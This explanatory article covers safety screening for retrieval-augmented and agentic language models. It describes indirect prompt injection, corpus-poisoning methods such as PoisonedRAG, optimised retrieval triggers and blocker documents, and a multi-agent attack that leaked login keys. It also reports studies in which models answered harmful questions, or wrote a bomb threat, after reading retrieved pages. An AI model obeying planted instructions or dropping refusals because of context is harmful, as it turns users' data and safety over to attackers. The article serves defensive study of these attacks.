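# Safety screening for retrieval corpora, tool outputs and few-shot example stores

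## What text reaches a language model after training, and where can it be checked?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, and its parameters stop changing when training ends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as frozen snapshots of world knowledge. Yesterday's prices or a company's customer records have to come from outside when the model is used. Products built on these models therefore fetch documents, open emails and look up old cases, then give the model the results together with the question. The context is all the text a model receives for one response.

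Safety screening means checking that incoming text for material that would mislead the model or get it to act against its users' interests. A screen is any check that blocks, removes or alters text before it reaches the model. Developers also filter training data, but text that arrives after training is harder to screen because outsiders write much of it and can tailor it to get past the screen.

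### How software assembles a context

The running example is a company's support assistant. It searches the help articles that staff write and the tickets that customers file, and it can send email and issue refunds. It also has an example store of tickets that staff have solved, and it copies a few into the context so that the model handles new cases the same way.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. Before the model writes a reply, the software around it, which engineers call the harness, builds the context. It starts with the developer's instructions on tone, refund limits and when to fetch a human, followed by the customer's message. It then adds passages found by search, two or three solved tickets, and any tool outputs, which are text, such as the order record, returned by programs the model has called.

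The company wrote the instructions and the customer wrote the message, but the authorship of most of the other text is less clear. The order record comes from the company's own database, but it may include a delivery note that the customer typed. A solved ticket quotes the person who opened it, who could be anyone with an account. Provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from and who could have written it, can therefore change partway through a single ticket or database entry.

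The harness joins all of this end to end, and the model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that trusted and untrusted text go through the same conversion. "Refund" becomes the same numbers in the developer's instructions and in a stranger's ticket, with no tag to record which one it came from.

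Current models use role tags to label text as system instructions, user message or tool output, and developers intend tool outputs to inform the model without commanding it. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and giving some roles priority over others is a tendency the model learned in training. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models distinguish these roles. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could only learn the effect of the tags. They then put text in the style of a model's own reasoning under a user tag. On average, the classifiers gave it an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and 2% of being user text. The style affected the classification more than the tag did, and this pattern held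 across several models.

Databases can prevent this sort of mix-up. The programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the visitor's input, which the database never runs as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no such slot. He writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and he thinks a complete fix may never come.

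Pant and colleagues try to prove that suspicion. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest achievable error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions to 1 when the distributions never overlap. Any overlap therefore means some error. For single tokens the overlap is obvious, since instructions and tickets share a vocabulary. For deeper layers, where the representations also depend on the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. Under that assumption, the theorem rules out a guarantee of error-free separation, but it doesn't estimate how often a well-trained model will confuse the two kinds of text.

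Another design, *ASIDE* (2025), rotates the embeddings of data tokens so that, from the start, they differ from those of instructions. This makes it easier for the model to ignore planted commands. ASIDE is a research architecture, and ordinary models embed data and instructions the same way.

### Two routes in: retrieval and tools

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages from a document collection, called the corpus, and places them in the model's context before the model answers a question.

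1. Software converts every article and ticket to plain text and splits it into chunks. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest 300 to 500 tokens with a 10–15% overlap. One reason for splitting is that the next step has a size limit: Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, give 512 tokens for one embedding model.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together.
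3. An index stores the embeddings, often with a keyword index beside them and notes on date and author.
4. When the customer asks about the kettle, the system embeds the question too and scores every chunk against it. The usual score is cosine similarity, (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖), which is high when the two lists of numbers point the same way. The k best-scoring chunks come back.
5. A slower and more accurate model may re-rank the candidates. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend re-ranking about a hundred and passing on six to twelve.
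6. The model answers. In the notation of Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, the answer is y = F(q, R(q, D), P): a function of the question q, the passages R retrieved from the corpus D, and the developer's prompt P.

The similarity score measures how closely a text resembles the question, regardless of whether the text is true or who wrote it. A customer's ticket that misstates the refund policy can therefore outrank the official article if its wording is closer to the next customer's question. New tickets also arrive all day, and the index becomes outdated unless they are added.

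The other way text reaches a trained model is through tools. An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools in several steps. In a 2025 engineering post, Anthropic describes simple agents as while-loops that alternate between model calls and tool calls. The model writes out a call, such as a request for the order record. The harness runs it, appends the output to the context and calls the model again. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) writes the run as one chain, C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ and so on, where C₁ is the opening context, each G is a model output, each R is a tool's response, and ⊕ means joining end to end.

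Tool outputs stay in the context, so a sentence that came in with the second one is still there at the ninth step, when the assistant decides on the refund. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in real runs with Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and other recent models, tool outputs took up the largest share of the context and kept growing. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that in benchmark runs, agents later used 27% of the tokens in tool outputs, and that 36% of the outputs went entirely unused even though the harness kept them in the context until the end of the run.

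Deleting surplus text would give an attacker less room to hide something, but it is hard to know in advance which lines matter. Tool outputs also mix prose with file paths and identifiers, where one changed character can break a later step, so a screen that rewrites text must leave those unchanged.

### Why a training-data filter does not reach this text

A training-data filter runs over a fixed collection of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, removed documents from the training data so that the resulting models would lack hazardous biological knowledge. One of its lightest filter settings removed 0.94% of the documents in the main training phase and 2.02% in the shorter phase that followed. The developers could run the filter in stages, train models on data from stronger and weaker versions of it, and compare the results before release.

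The tickets a support assistant reads are written after the developer has filtered the model's training data, so they have to be screened separately. Someone writing a harmful ticket may know what the screen looks for and can reword and resubmit it until a version gets through. The screening often has to finish while a customer waits. Filtering the training data doesn't make this screening unnecessary, because the model can still use dangerous text that someone puts in its context.

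### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In the direct form, the attacker is a user who types something meant to override the developer's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, identified and named the indirect form, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will later read as data, without interacting with the application. Earlier work had assumed that the person prompting the model was the attacker. They argued that the line between data and instructions blurs once an application retrieves text.

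They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4-based chat, code-completion engines and applications they built themselves. The carriers they listed still cover most cases: web pages and social media posts, imported code, emails sent straight to the victim, documents in a private collection, and text that a user copies from a hostile site and pastes in. They also found that an injection could be copied into an assistant's memory and persist into later sessions. Microsoft notes in its 2025 account *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that even a plain text file can carry an injection.

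In the support assistant, a customer who types "ignore the refund limit" is attempting direct injection. If the same words are in a ticket from last month, and the search retrieves that ticket for somebody else, the injection is indirect. Blocking that person's account achieves nothing, because they didn't write the text. A customer can also combine the two by filing a ticket that contains the words and then asking the assistant about it. The attacker is again the user, but the text arrives through the search.

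### Four kinds of bad content

Planted instructions get most of the attention. They are one of four kinds of content that a screen might need to stop.

- A planted instruction tells the model to do something its users did not ask for. A ticket might direct the assistant to email other customers' details to an outside address.
- A false claim gives no orders. A ticket says the refund window is now two years, and the assistant repeats it. Tran and colleagues draw this distinction among planted documents, separating those that act as misleading evidence from those that carry instructions. Adding documents to a corpus in order to change what the system answers is called corpus poisoning, whichever sort they are.
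- Hazardous information may be perfectly accurate: working directions for making a poison, say, in a document that the search returns to anyone who asks.
- An example of bad behaviour shows the model something it should not imitate. Suppose the store of solved tickets contains several in which staff paid out without looking up the order. Every word in them is true and nobody is commanding anything, yet the model has them in its context precisely so that it will do likewise. The attacks collected by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, include records planted in agents' memories and poisoned code examples.

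A detector scores a text for signs of injection and flags it if the score is above a threshold. A planted instruction gives it something to look for, because commands addressed to an assistant are unusual in a complaint about a kettle. The false refund window and the bad precedent contain much less that a detector could flag. Catching the first requires knowing the real refund window, and catching the second requires a judgment about how staff should have handled the case.

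### Four places to check

The company can first check text when storing it. At that point it has time, usually knows who submitted the text, and can hold a doubtful ticket for a person to read, but it does not yet know which question the ticket will answer. Xu and colleagues count 42 papers on attacks that act mainly on stored knowledge, but only 4 on defences that do. These counts do not measure how often real attackers target stored text.

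A check at retrieval can use the question and compare the candidate texts with one another. It can therefore detect that one ticket contradicts five help articles, which a check of the ticket alone on arrival could not.

A check just before text enters the context repeats earlier screening for many passages, but it can also catch changes made after retrieval. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) studies an attacker who rewrites passages at that stage, for instance through a compromised cache or a rendering step that changes the text. A check at retrieval would have approved the earlier version. The point of entry into the context is also usually the only place to examine a live web page or an incoming email, which may never have passed through the company's index. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, place their two essential trust boundaries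 at storage and at entry into the prompt.

The last checkpoint comes before the model's action is carried out. The model has already processed the text by then, so this check is not strictly a screen. It examines the proposed refund or email, and it can be ordinary code that blocks any refund above the price of the order and any email to an address that does not belong to the customer. David C wants designers to put more effort into safeguards of this type than into keeping malicious text out, and the theorem of Pant and colleagues does not apply where a separate program makes the decision. The check does not help when the harm is in the answer itself, such as when the model tells a customer the wrong refund window, because there is no tool call to block.

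### Measuring a screen

A detector's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful texts it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts it flags. Lowering the flagging threshold raises both rates, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

Even a small false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 tickets arrive in a day, 10 of them carry planted instructions, and the detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the 10 and also flags about 100 harmless tickets, so reviewers read about eleven harmless tickets for every real attack. The problem is worse for agents because false alarms accumulate over a run. If a run involves 30 harmless tool outputs and the detector errs independently on each at the same 1% rate, about one run in four will trigger a false alarm.

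Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, so it depends heavily on what the experimenter counts as an attempt. Chang and colleagues criticize most evaluations of indirect injection for putting the malicious text straight into the context. These evaluations measure what the model does with the text, but not whether a search would have found it.

Whether the attacker knew about the defence matters just as much. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence in use, and a screen that stops 99% of a fixed test set may do far worse against an attacker who keeps rewording. Even an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts, and has an independent 1% chance of success on each one, has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, and filing a support ticket is free.

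## Can a model look up dangerous material that was filtered out of its training data?

A model can look up filtered material if it is in a source the model can search. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this as one of the limits on what training-time safeguards can guarantee. This can happen without anyone planting a document, and the person asking may be the only one with bad intentions.

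### What a filter removes and a search puts back

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* has two stages. The first is a text search for key terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on biology that could bear on weapons. More than 90% of training documents contained fewer than two of those terms and were kept without further checks. The rest went to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to separate worrying biology from ordinary biology. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the main model.

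The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all of the text and some on filtered text. Their strongest filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word list caught, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the dangerous topics, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

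Training-data filters are becoming more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, compared with about 1/30 to match a document-filtered model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

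*Deep Ignorance* tested how filtered models use text they receive after training. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. They asked for questions that an expert could answer unaided and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model answered the questions once without the abstracts and once with them. The filtered models did well when they had the abstracts.

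This result is less surprising than it may sound, because the researchers had asked for questions that anyone with the abstract could answer. The models also had not been through instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant and usually teaches it to refuse some requests. The test shows that a filtered model can pick a fact out of a passage. It doesn't show whether an assistant would agree to do so, or whether a filtered model could follow a technical paper that assumes background knowledge the model lacks.

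Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the answer was in the context. Circuit breaking is an extra round of training that leaves the model's internal activations alone on harmless text but, on harmful text, pushes them in a direction unrelated to the original one, so the later layers get little usable information. No defence in the paper resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned the model on the missing subject and then supplied the abstract. That attack is mostly a problem for models whose weights anyone can download. Companies that keep their weights private have a different problem, because a circuit-broken model will presumably also fail a vaccine researcher who shows it the same abstract for a good reason.

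### When the answer is in the documents

Most assistants depend heavily on refusals, which means the model has learned not to give a harmful answer that it may know or have in its context. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested how well refusal training works when a model is given retrieved documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, on subjects from fraud to explosives, and tested five open models on a balanced set of 346. They asked each model every question four times: with no documents, with an article containing at least part of the answer, with articles on the same topic that did not answer it, and with unrelated articles on subjects like birds and gardening. They put the articles straight into the context so that a model couldn't appear safe just because a search engine had failed to find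 the right article.

The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly, so the low figures are the good ones.

| Model | No documents | Answer in the document | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
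| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

All five models gave far more correct answers when the answer was in the context. Skill at reading documents does not explain the differences between the models, because Phi-4 was the best at answering ordinary questions from documents but gave the fewest correct answers to the harmful ones.

The last column offers little reassurance, because in every condition with documents, the prompt told the model to answer only from them. A model given only gardening articles therefore often replied that they lacked the information. For example, when asked how a certain book describes causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 without documents refused because the subject was harmful. With the gardening articles, it apologised that they didn't mention the book. Both replies are safe, but the second gives no reason to expect a refusal once somebody adds a document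 that contains the answer.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured harmfulness separately from accuracy, counting an answer as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers judged it so. The harmfulness rates were lower than the accuracy rates, but they were also highest when the answer was in the document. The classifiers passed some correct answers because they read as history, and others because they began with a disclaimer that the information was for educational purposes before describing the technique in detail.

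The classifiers did not agree very well. LlamaGuard and WildGuard scored 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. ShieldGemma scored 0.47 and 0.48 against the other two. It checks for four kinds of content, which don't include fraud, and it flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud, while the others flagged around 15%. The accuracy labels are more reliable, since the model that assigned them agreed with human annotators on 95–96% of a sample of 100.

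All five are fairly small open models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial ones because sending them such questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

### Do harmless documents weaken refusals too?

A document that contains the answer is an obvious hazard. Researchers disagree about whether harmless documents also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

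*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the eleven gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Yet the researchers' classifiers labelled nothing unsafe in 94.7% of the retrieved sets, and with those sets alone, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. The corresponding rise for GPT-4o was from 3.6% to 11.4%, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.3% to 0.7%. Gemma-7B seemed unaffected, but it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the text it was given, so it was probably just bad at the task.

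An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes repurposed harmless information, such as by turning a passage on police use of GPS trackers into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. At other times, it drew on information from its training despite being instructed to use only the documents. They suspect that refusals don't carry over from safety training because requests to summarise sources look unlike the requests used there.

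One weakness of the study by An and colleagues is that it counted a paragraph as unsafe only if two classifiers both flagged it, so a paragraph with useful detail in neutral language could pass as safe. Some of the effect they attribute to safe documents may come from documents that contained such detail.

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, studied agents that decide whether and what to search. On one set of harmful instructions, a plain Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers 16.2% of the time. The rate rose to 29.1% when the model worked as a search agent, and to 44.3% when it had to retrieve for every question. The 14-billion-parameter version's rate hardly changed when it worked as an agent (10.5% to 11.8%) but roughly doubled when it had to retrieve. The researchers also tested filtering on a 7B agent that they had trained further to search well. Removing unsafe documents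 from its search results lowered the harmful rate from 32.4% to 31.7%, and blocking unsafe search queries lowered it to 30.5%.

Retraining the agent with rewards for safe, helpful answers and penalties for unsafe queries cut the harmful rate to 2.2%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary trivia questions. That figure is probably too low, because the model that judged the answers had also assigned the rewards during training. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the rate still fell from 34.5% to 7.2%. On a set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, retraining also raised the refusal rate from 1.0% to 12.1%.

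*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports that models complied more with harmful requests after fetching a web page on the subject, even when the page argued against the behaviour. The test framework, AgentREVEAL, paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages, rated from those that argue against the behaviour to those that help with it. Eight open models fetched a page and then answered the request, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 with no page, 2.91 with the most helpful pages and 2.25 with the pages most opposed to the behaviour. Nawal and colleagues call the increase with opposing pages the Safe Source Paradox. The average across all off-topic pages was 1.72, so fetching a page did not by itself raise the scores.

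In one case, Qwen-2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote one after fetching a page of fire-warden training on how to evacuate a building and report a threat.

The page contained no threats to copy, so the words must have come from the model. Nawal and colleagues checked this on two Qwen models and found that about 90% of the three-word sequences in such answers appeared nowhere on the page. They also measured the probability that each model would begin its answer with typical refusal words. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this probability dropped from 0.83 to 0.18 when the page was present. It recovered to 0.65 when they replaced the page's dangerous vocabulary with neutral terms but kept its warnings. The page's subject seems to make refusal less likely, regardless of how the page treats that subject.

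The average score also depended slightly on timing. It was 2.66 across all the pages, but fell to 2.44 when the agent fetched the page in an earlier, harmless turn before receiving the harmful request.

The paradox is much weaker on commercial models. Opposed pages raised the score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nawal and colleagues excluded requests to reproduce copyrighted text from these figures because opposed pages on that topic tend to cover enforcement and contain little about the work requested. For those requests, opposed pages sharply lowered the score on four of the six commercial models.

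*RAG-Safety-Bench* supports the claim only in part. With same-topic articles that lacked the answer, the judged harmfulness of Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to about its level without documents, or lower. Phi-4 stayed slightly above that level and Qwen well above it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser checked each set of articles against the particular question, a stricter test of harmlessness than An and colleagues used.

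The two 2026 papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since their results match for the three models they both tested. Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly more compliant in both. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B showed no reliable rise in compliance from opposed pages in AgentREVEAL and none from same-topic articles in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Harmless documents do weaken refusals in some models, but the effect may be less general than it looks, because three of the four models in *SafeSearch* are also from the Qwen-2.5 family. An and colleagues found the effect without testing any Qwen model, so it is not limited to that family. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, so an operator would have to test the one in use.

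### What a harm classifier can find in an index

The simplest way to screen for hazardous information is to run a classifier on each document before it is added to the collection and reject the dangerous ones. How much this would help depends on how often the collection contains answers to the harmful questions people ask.

Wikipedia seldom supplied dangerous material for the questions An and colleagues used. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 9.2% of the time overall and 7.9% when all the retrieved paragraphs were safe. A perfect classifier for retrieved paragraphs would therefore have lowered the rate by little more than one percentage point, assuming the affected questions then behaved like the others. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, where every question has an article that answers it, replacing that article with others on the same topic cut Ministral's rate of unsafe answers from 90.7% to 18.8%. An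 index of kettle manuals is surely closer to the Wikipedia case, but a virology institute's archive may be closer to *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

Real classifiers are far from perfect at this. Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, on their pages without showing it any request. It flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly help with a harmful act and 18.8% of the pages that oppose the act. In a second test, on a somewhat smaller selection of pages, it flagged 53.7% of the pages that help and 37.0% of those that oppose.

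Screening is hard partly because harm often depends on the question. A warning never to mix two cleaning products has to name them, and it belongs in a help centre. When Nawal and colleagues showed Llama Guard the harmful request and the page together, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. However, it was reacting largely to the request. It flagged 97.1% of the harmful requests on their own, but only 35.0% of cases when the same pages came with a neutral request to summarise them. A screen at storage has no request to check, and a user who words the request blandly removes that signal from later screens too.

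The size of the unit being screened also matters. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens because harmful passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, and filtering whole documents means either losing the good text or keeping the bad. Search indexes already store documents in chunks, so an operator can reject one chunk and keep the rest of a manual. But chunking is unlikely to help by itself. When Nawal and colleagues gave six models only the five chunks that best matched the harmful request, the harm score was 0.88 higher than without retrieval, compared with 0.92 higher with whole pages. Short summaries reduced the increase to 0.58. Both methods keep the relevant material, and its relevance is what raised the score.

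Even a flawless classifier would correctly leave the fire-warden page in place. If a harmless page can trigger harmful knowledge that the model already has, the fix has to be applied to the model, as in *SafeSearch*, or to its output. Nawal and colleagues also tried Llama Guard on the finished answers, where it cut the share of harmful ones from 46.4% to 5.1%, a much larger reduction than anyone got by cleaning up the documents. However, it wrongly flagged 21–25% of acceptable answers, which is too high a rate for many products.

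### Opening a collection to some users only

Much dangerous biology is also useful, and deleting it from an index takes it away from people who need it for vaccines. In a footnote, *Deep Ignorance* instead suggests training the model on filtered data, keeping the dual-use material in a separate collection, and letting the model search that collection only for trusted users. A filtered model can still use information it is shown, which is a weakness when anyone can download the weights but would be an advantage in this setup.

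Access controls base the decision on who is searching rather than on what the text says. The software checks an account's permissions before it searches, as it would for payroll records, so no classifier has to judge at that point whether a paragraph on viral transmission is dangerous. The sensitive documents still have to be sorted into the right collection, but the sorting can be cautious, because a harmless paper restricted by mistake is still available to people with access.

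The arrangement would need to meet three conditions. The filtering has to be thorough, or the model will answer everyone from memory. The version that trusted users get can't have circuit breaking, which would stop the model from using the collection. Untrusted users can't have open web search or the ability to paste in papers, because either would let them supply the missing text. That last condition rules out most general-purpose assistants. The arrangement could suit a specialised research tool, but the footnote is only an untested proposal, with no account of who would decide which users to trust.

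### Could the user have searched without the model?

*Deep Ignorance* raises an objection to its own result. If a model can find the dangerous text with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model adds little. Indira Saravanan and Fraser similarly defend publishing their benchmark on the grounds that all of it comes from Wikipedia, so it makes nothing meaningfully easier to obtain.

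The objection is largely right about the tests that produced the most striking numbers. Someone who can read the Wikipedia article on a bomb gains little from a model that repeats a line of it. The same objection applies to the 1,000 questions in *Deep Ignorance*, since a layperson with the abstract could answer them without a model. We can't learn much from either test about extra danger in the world, but both show that a safeguard which seemed to work stops working when the context changes.

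The argument is weaker when the collection is private, because the user may have no other way to reach the documents. It also assumes that the harmful content comes from the documents, and Nawal and colleagues found cases where it came from the model. A search engine would have returned the fire-warden page and left the user to write the threat. Thorough filtering of the training data should prevent such cases when the harmful content requires specialist knowledge, because the model would have little of that knowledge to add. It would not help with a bomb threat, which takes no expertise to write. Running AgentREVEAL's pages past the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* would be a fairly easy way to test this.

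None of these experiments measures how much labour a model saves by finding, combining and explaining scattered sources, which is what most people who worry about retrieval of hazardous information have in mind. Measuring it would require giving two groups of people the same task and the same search engine, and giving only one group the model.

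## How does a planted document get retrieved and change an answer?

A customer who wants the support assistant to promise everyone a two-year refund window can file a ticket that states one. This works only if the search returns that ticket when someone asks about refunds and the model then repeats the claim. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*.

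An attack succeeds only if the search returns the planted text and the text then changes the answer. Its success rate is the share of questions that pass the first stage, multiplied by the share of those that also pass the second. An attacker who manages 90% at each stage succeeds 81% of the time. Some of the most alarming figures in this field cover only one of the two stages.

### How a planted text outranks a genuine one

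To find the cosine similarity of two embeddings, multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both.

This example uses invented embeddings with three entries each, whereas real embeddings have hundreds or thousands. A customer asks how long they have to return a kettle. The question's embedding is (2, 2, 1), whose length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The returns policy has the embedding (2, 1, 2), also of length 3, so its similarity to the question is (4 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) = 0.889. The search passes the two best matches to the model.

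The attacker's ticket about the two-year window has the embedding (4, 4, 7) and scores 0.852, so it ranks third, too low to be passed to the model. The attacker then pastes the customer's question at the top of the ticket. Many embedding models pool the tokens of a text, so suppose that pasting the question adds its numbers to the ticket's and gives (6, 6, 8).

| Text | Embedding | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
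|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle care guide | (2, 6, 3) | 0.905 | 1 | 2 |
| Returns policy | (2, 1, 2) | 0.889 | 2 | 3 |
| Ticket with the false claim | (4, 4, 7) | 0.852 | 3 | – |
| The same ticket with the question pasted in | (6, 6, 8) | 0.915 | – | 1 |

The ticket now ranks first, and the returns policy has dropped out of the top two. The model receives a false refund window and a care guide that doesn't mention refunds, so nothing in its context contradicts the attacker.

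*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) measures the gap as a score margin, the similarity of the best planted text minus that of the best genuine one. Here the margin rose from −0.053 to +0.010. A small positive margin is enough because the search returns the highest-scoring texts, however slight the difference in scores.

### PoisonedRAG: five texts among millions

The first version of *PoisonedRAG* appeared in February 2024, and most later work in the field includes a comparison with its attack. Zou and colleagues build each planted text from two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to change the answer. In the version for an attacker who knows nothing about the search system, the retrieval part is just a copy of the question. The other part is a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that supports a false answer the attacker chose.

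The experiments used 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, with five planted texts per question and a search that returned five passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions on Natural Questions (2.7 million passages), 99% on HotpotQA (5.2 million) and 91% on MS MARCO (8.8 million). The rates with GPT-4 were similar. A more elaborate version of the attack, for an attacker who has the retriever's parameters, also reached 97% on Natural Questions.

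On some collections, each half of the text is less effective without the other. When Zou and colleagues planted only copies of the question, the copies filled all five retrieval places but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. When they planted only the false passages, about half reached the top five on Natural Questions, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the false passages alone worked every time. A false claim about a subject already resembles questions on that subject, so it may rank highly without a copy of the question.

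The 97% figure comes from conditions that favor the attacker. The attacker plants five texts and the search returns five, so in a typical successful attack the model sees only five versions of the same false claim. The figure is weak evidence of what happens when the search also returns genuine passages that contradict the claim.

### Getting an instruction past the search

A planted command to email out someone's files is harder to get ranked highly, because it looks nothing like a user's question about, for example, travel expenses. Chang and colleagues tested this on 11 public collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, by planting one malicious text for each of 100 ordinary questions per collection. The plain malicious text never appeared in the top five search results on any collection.

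They then divided the planted text into an attack fragment, which contains the instruction, and a trigger fragment, a short run of tokens that serves only to raise the similarity score. An automated procedure finds the trigger by submitting texts to the embedding model and reading back their embeddings, without access to the collection or the model's inner workings. This cost 21 cents per question with OpenAI's model.

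With triggers of five to ten tokens, the planted text reached the top five almost every time on seven of the collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of debating arguments, were harder, but triggers of around 15 tokens usually raised the success rate above 80%. The attack also nearly always worked against eight embedding models, from small open ones to commercial services. Those models were compared on a single collection of financial questions, so the study doesn't cover every pairing of model and collection.

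The attack's success depended on how closely the fifth-best genuine document matched the question. The size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, that document's similarity to the question averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. A help centre with one page on refunds is probably easier to attack than one with half a dozen.

Chang and colleagues describe copying the question, as *PoisonedRAG* does, as a weak alternative to an optimised trigger. On ArguAna it reached only about 20%. But they compared the methods at equal prefix lengths, and ArguAna's questions average 193 words, so a 15-token copy contains very little of the question. In their email experiments, copying the question put the malicious email in GPT-4o's top five every time on three of four single-agent tasks, and 56% of the time on the fourth. An attacker who can guess the question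 may therefore not need an optimised trigger.

In those email experiments, the researchers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model long since overtaken by newer ones, access to a real company's old email archive. They asked it ten routine questions and planted one malicious email for each. When several agents shared the work, the system ran the attacker's script and sent out private login keys in 80% of trials, which is the study's best-known result. With GPT-4o working as a single agent, this happened in 2–4% of trials. Retrieval was close to perfect in both cases, so the 80% depends heavily on how the multi-agent system divided its work. Chang and colleagues suspect that the agent running the code trusted a script from another agent and never saw the email it came from.

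### Stopping an answer

Some attackers may only want to stop the system from answering. For example, a company might want to keep a rival's product out of a shopping assistant's replies. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack of this kind. The attacker adds a "blocker" document that the search returns for a particular question, and the document leads the system to decline to answer. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper as showing that an attacker can disrupt retrieval without planting any instruction.

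Crowding out the genuine passages can have a similar effect. The copied questions that Zou and colleagues planted were ineffective at spreading a false answer, but they filled the context and left the model with no source to use. Retrieving more passages helps the defender somewhat. When Sung and colleagues planted five texts per question in SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, the share of questions with at least one relevant genuine document in the top ten results fell from 66% to 55%.

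Users would find this sort of attack hard to notice, because a reply that the documents don't cover the question looks the same whether or not a planted document caused it.

### Doing it with one document

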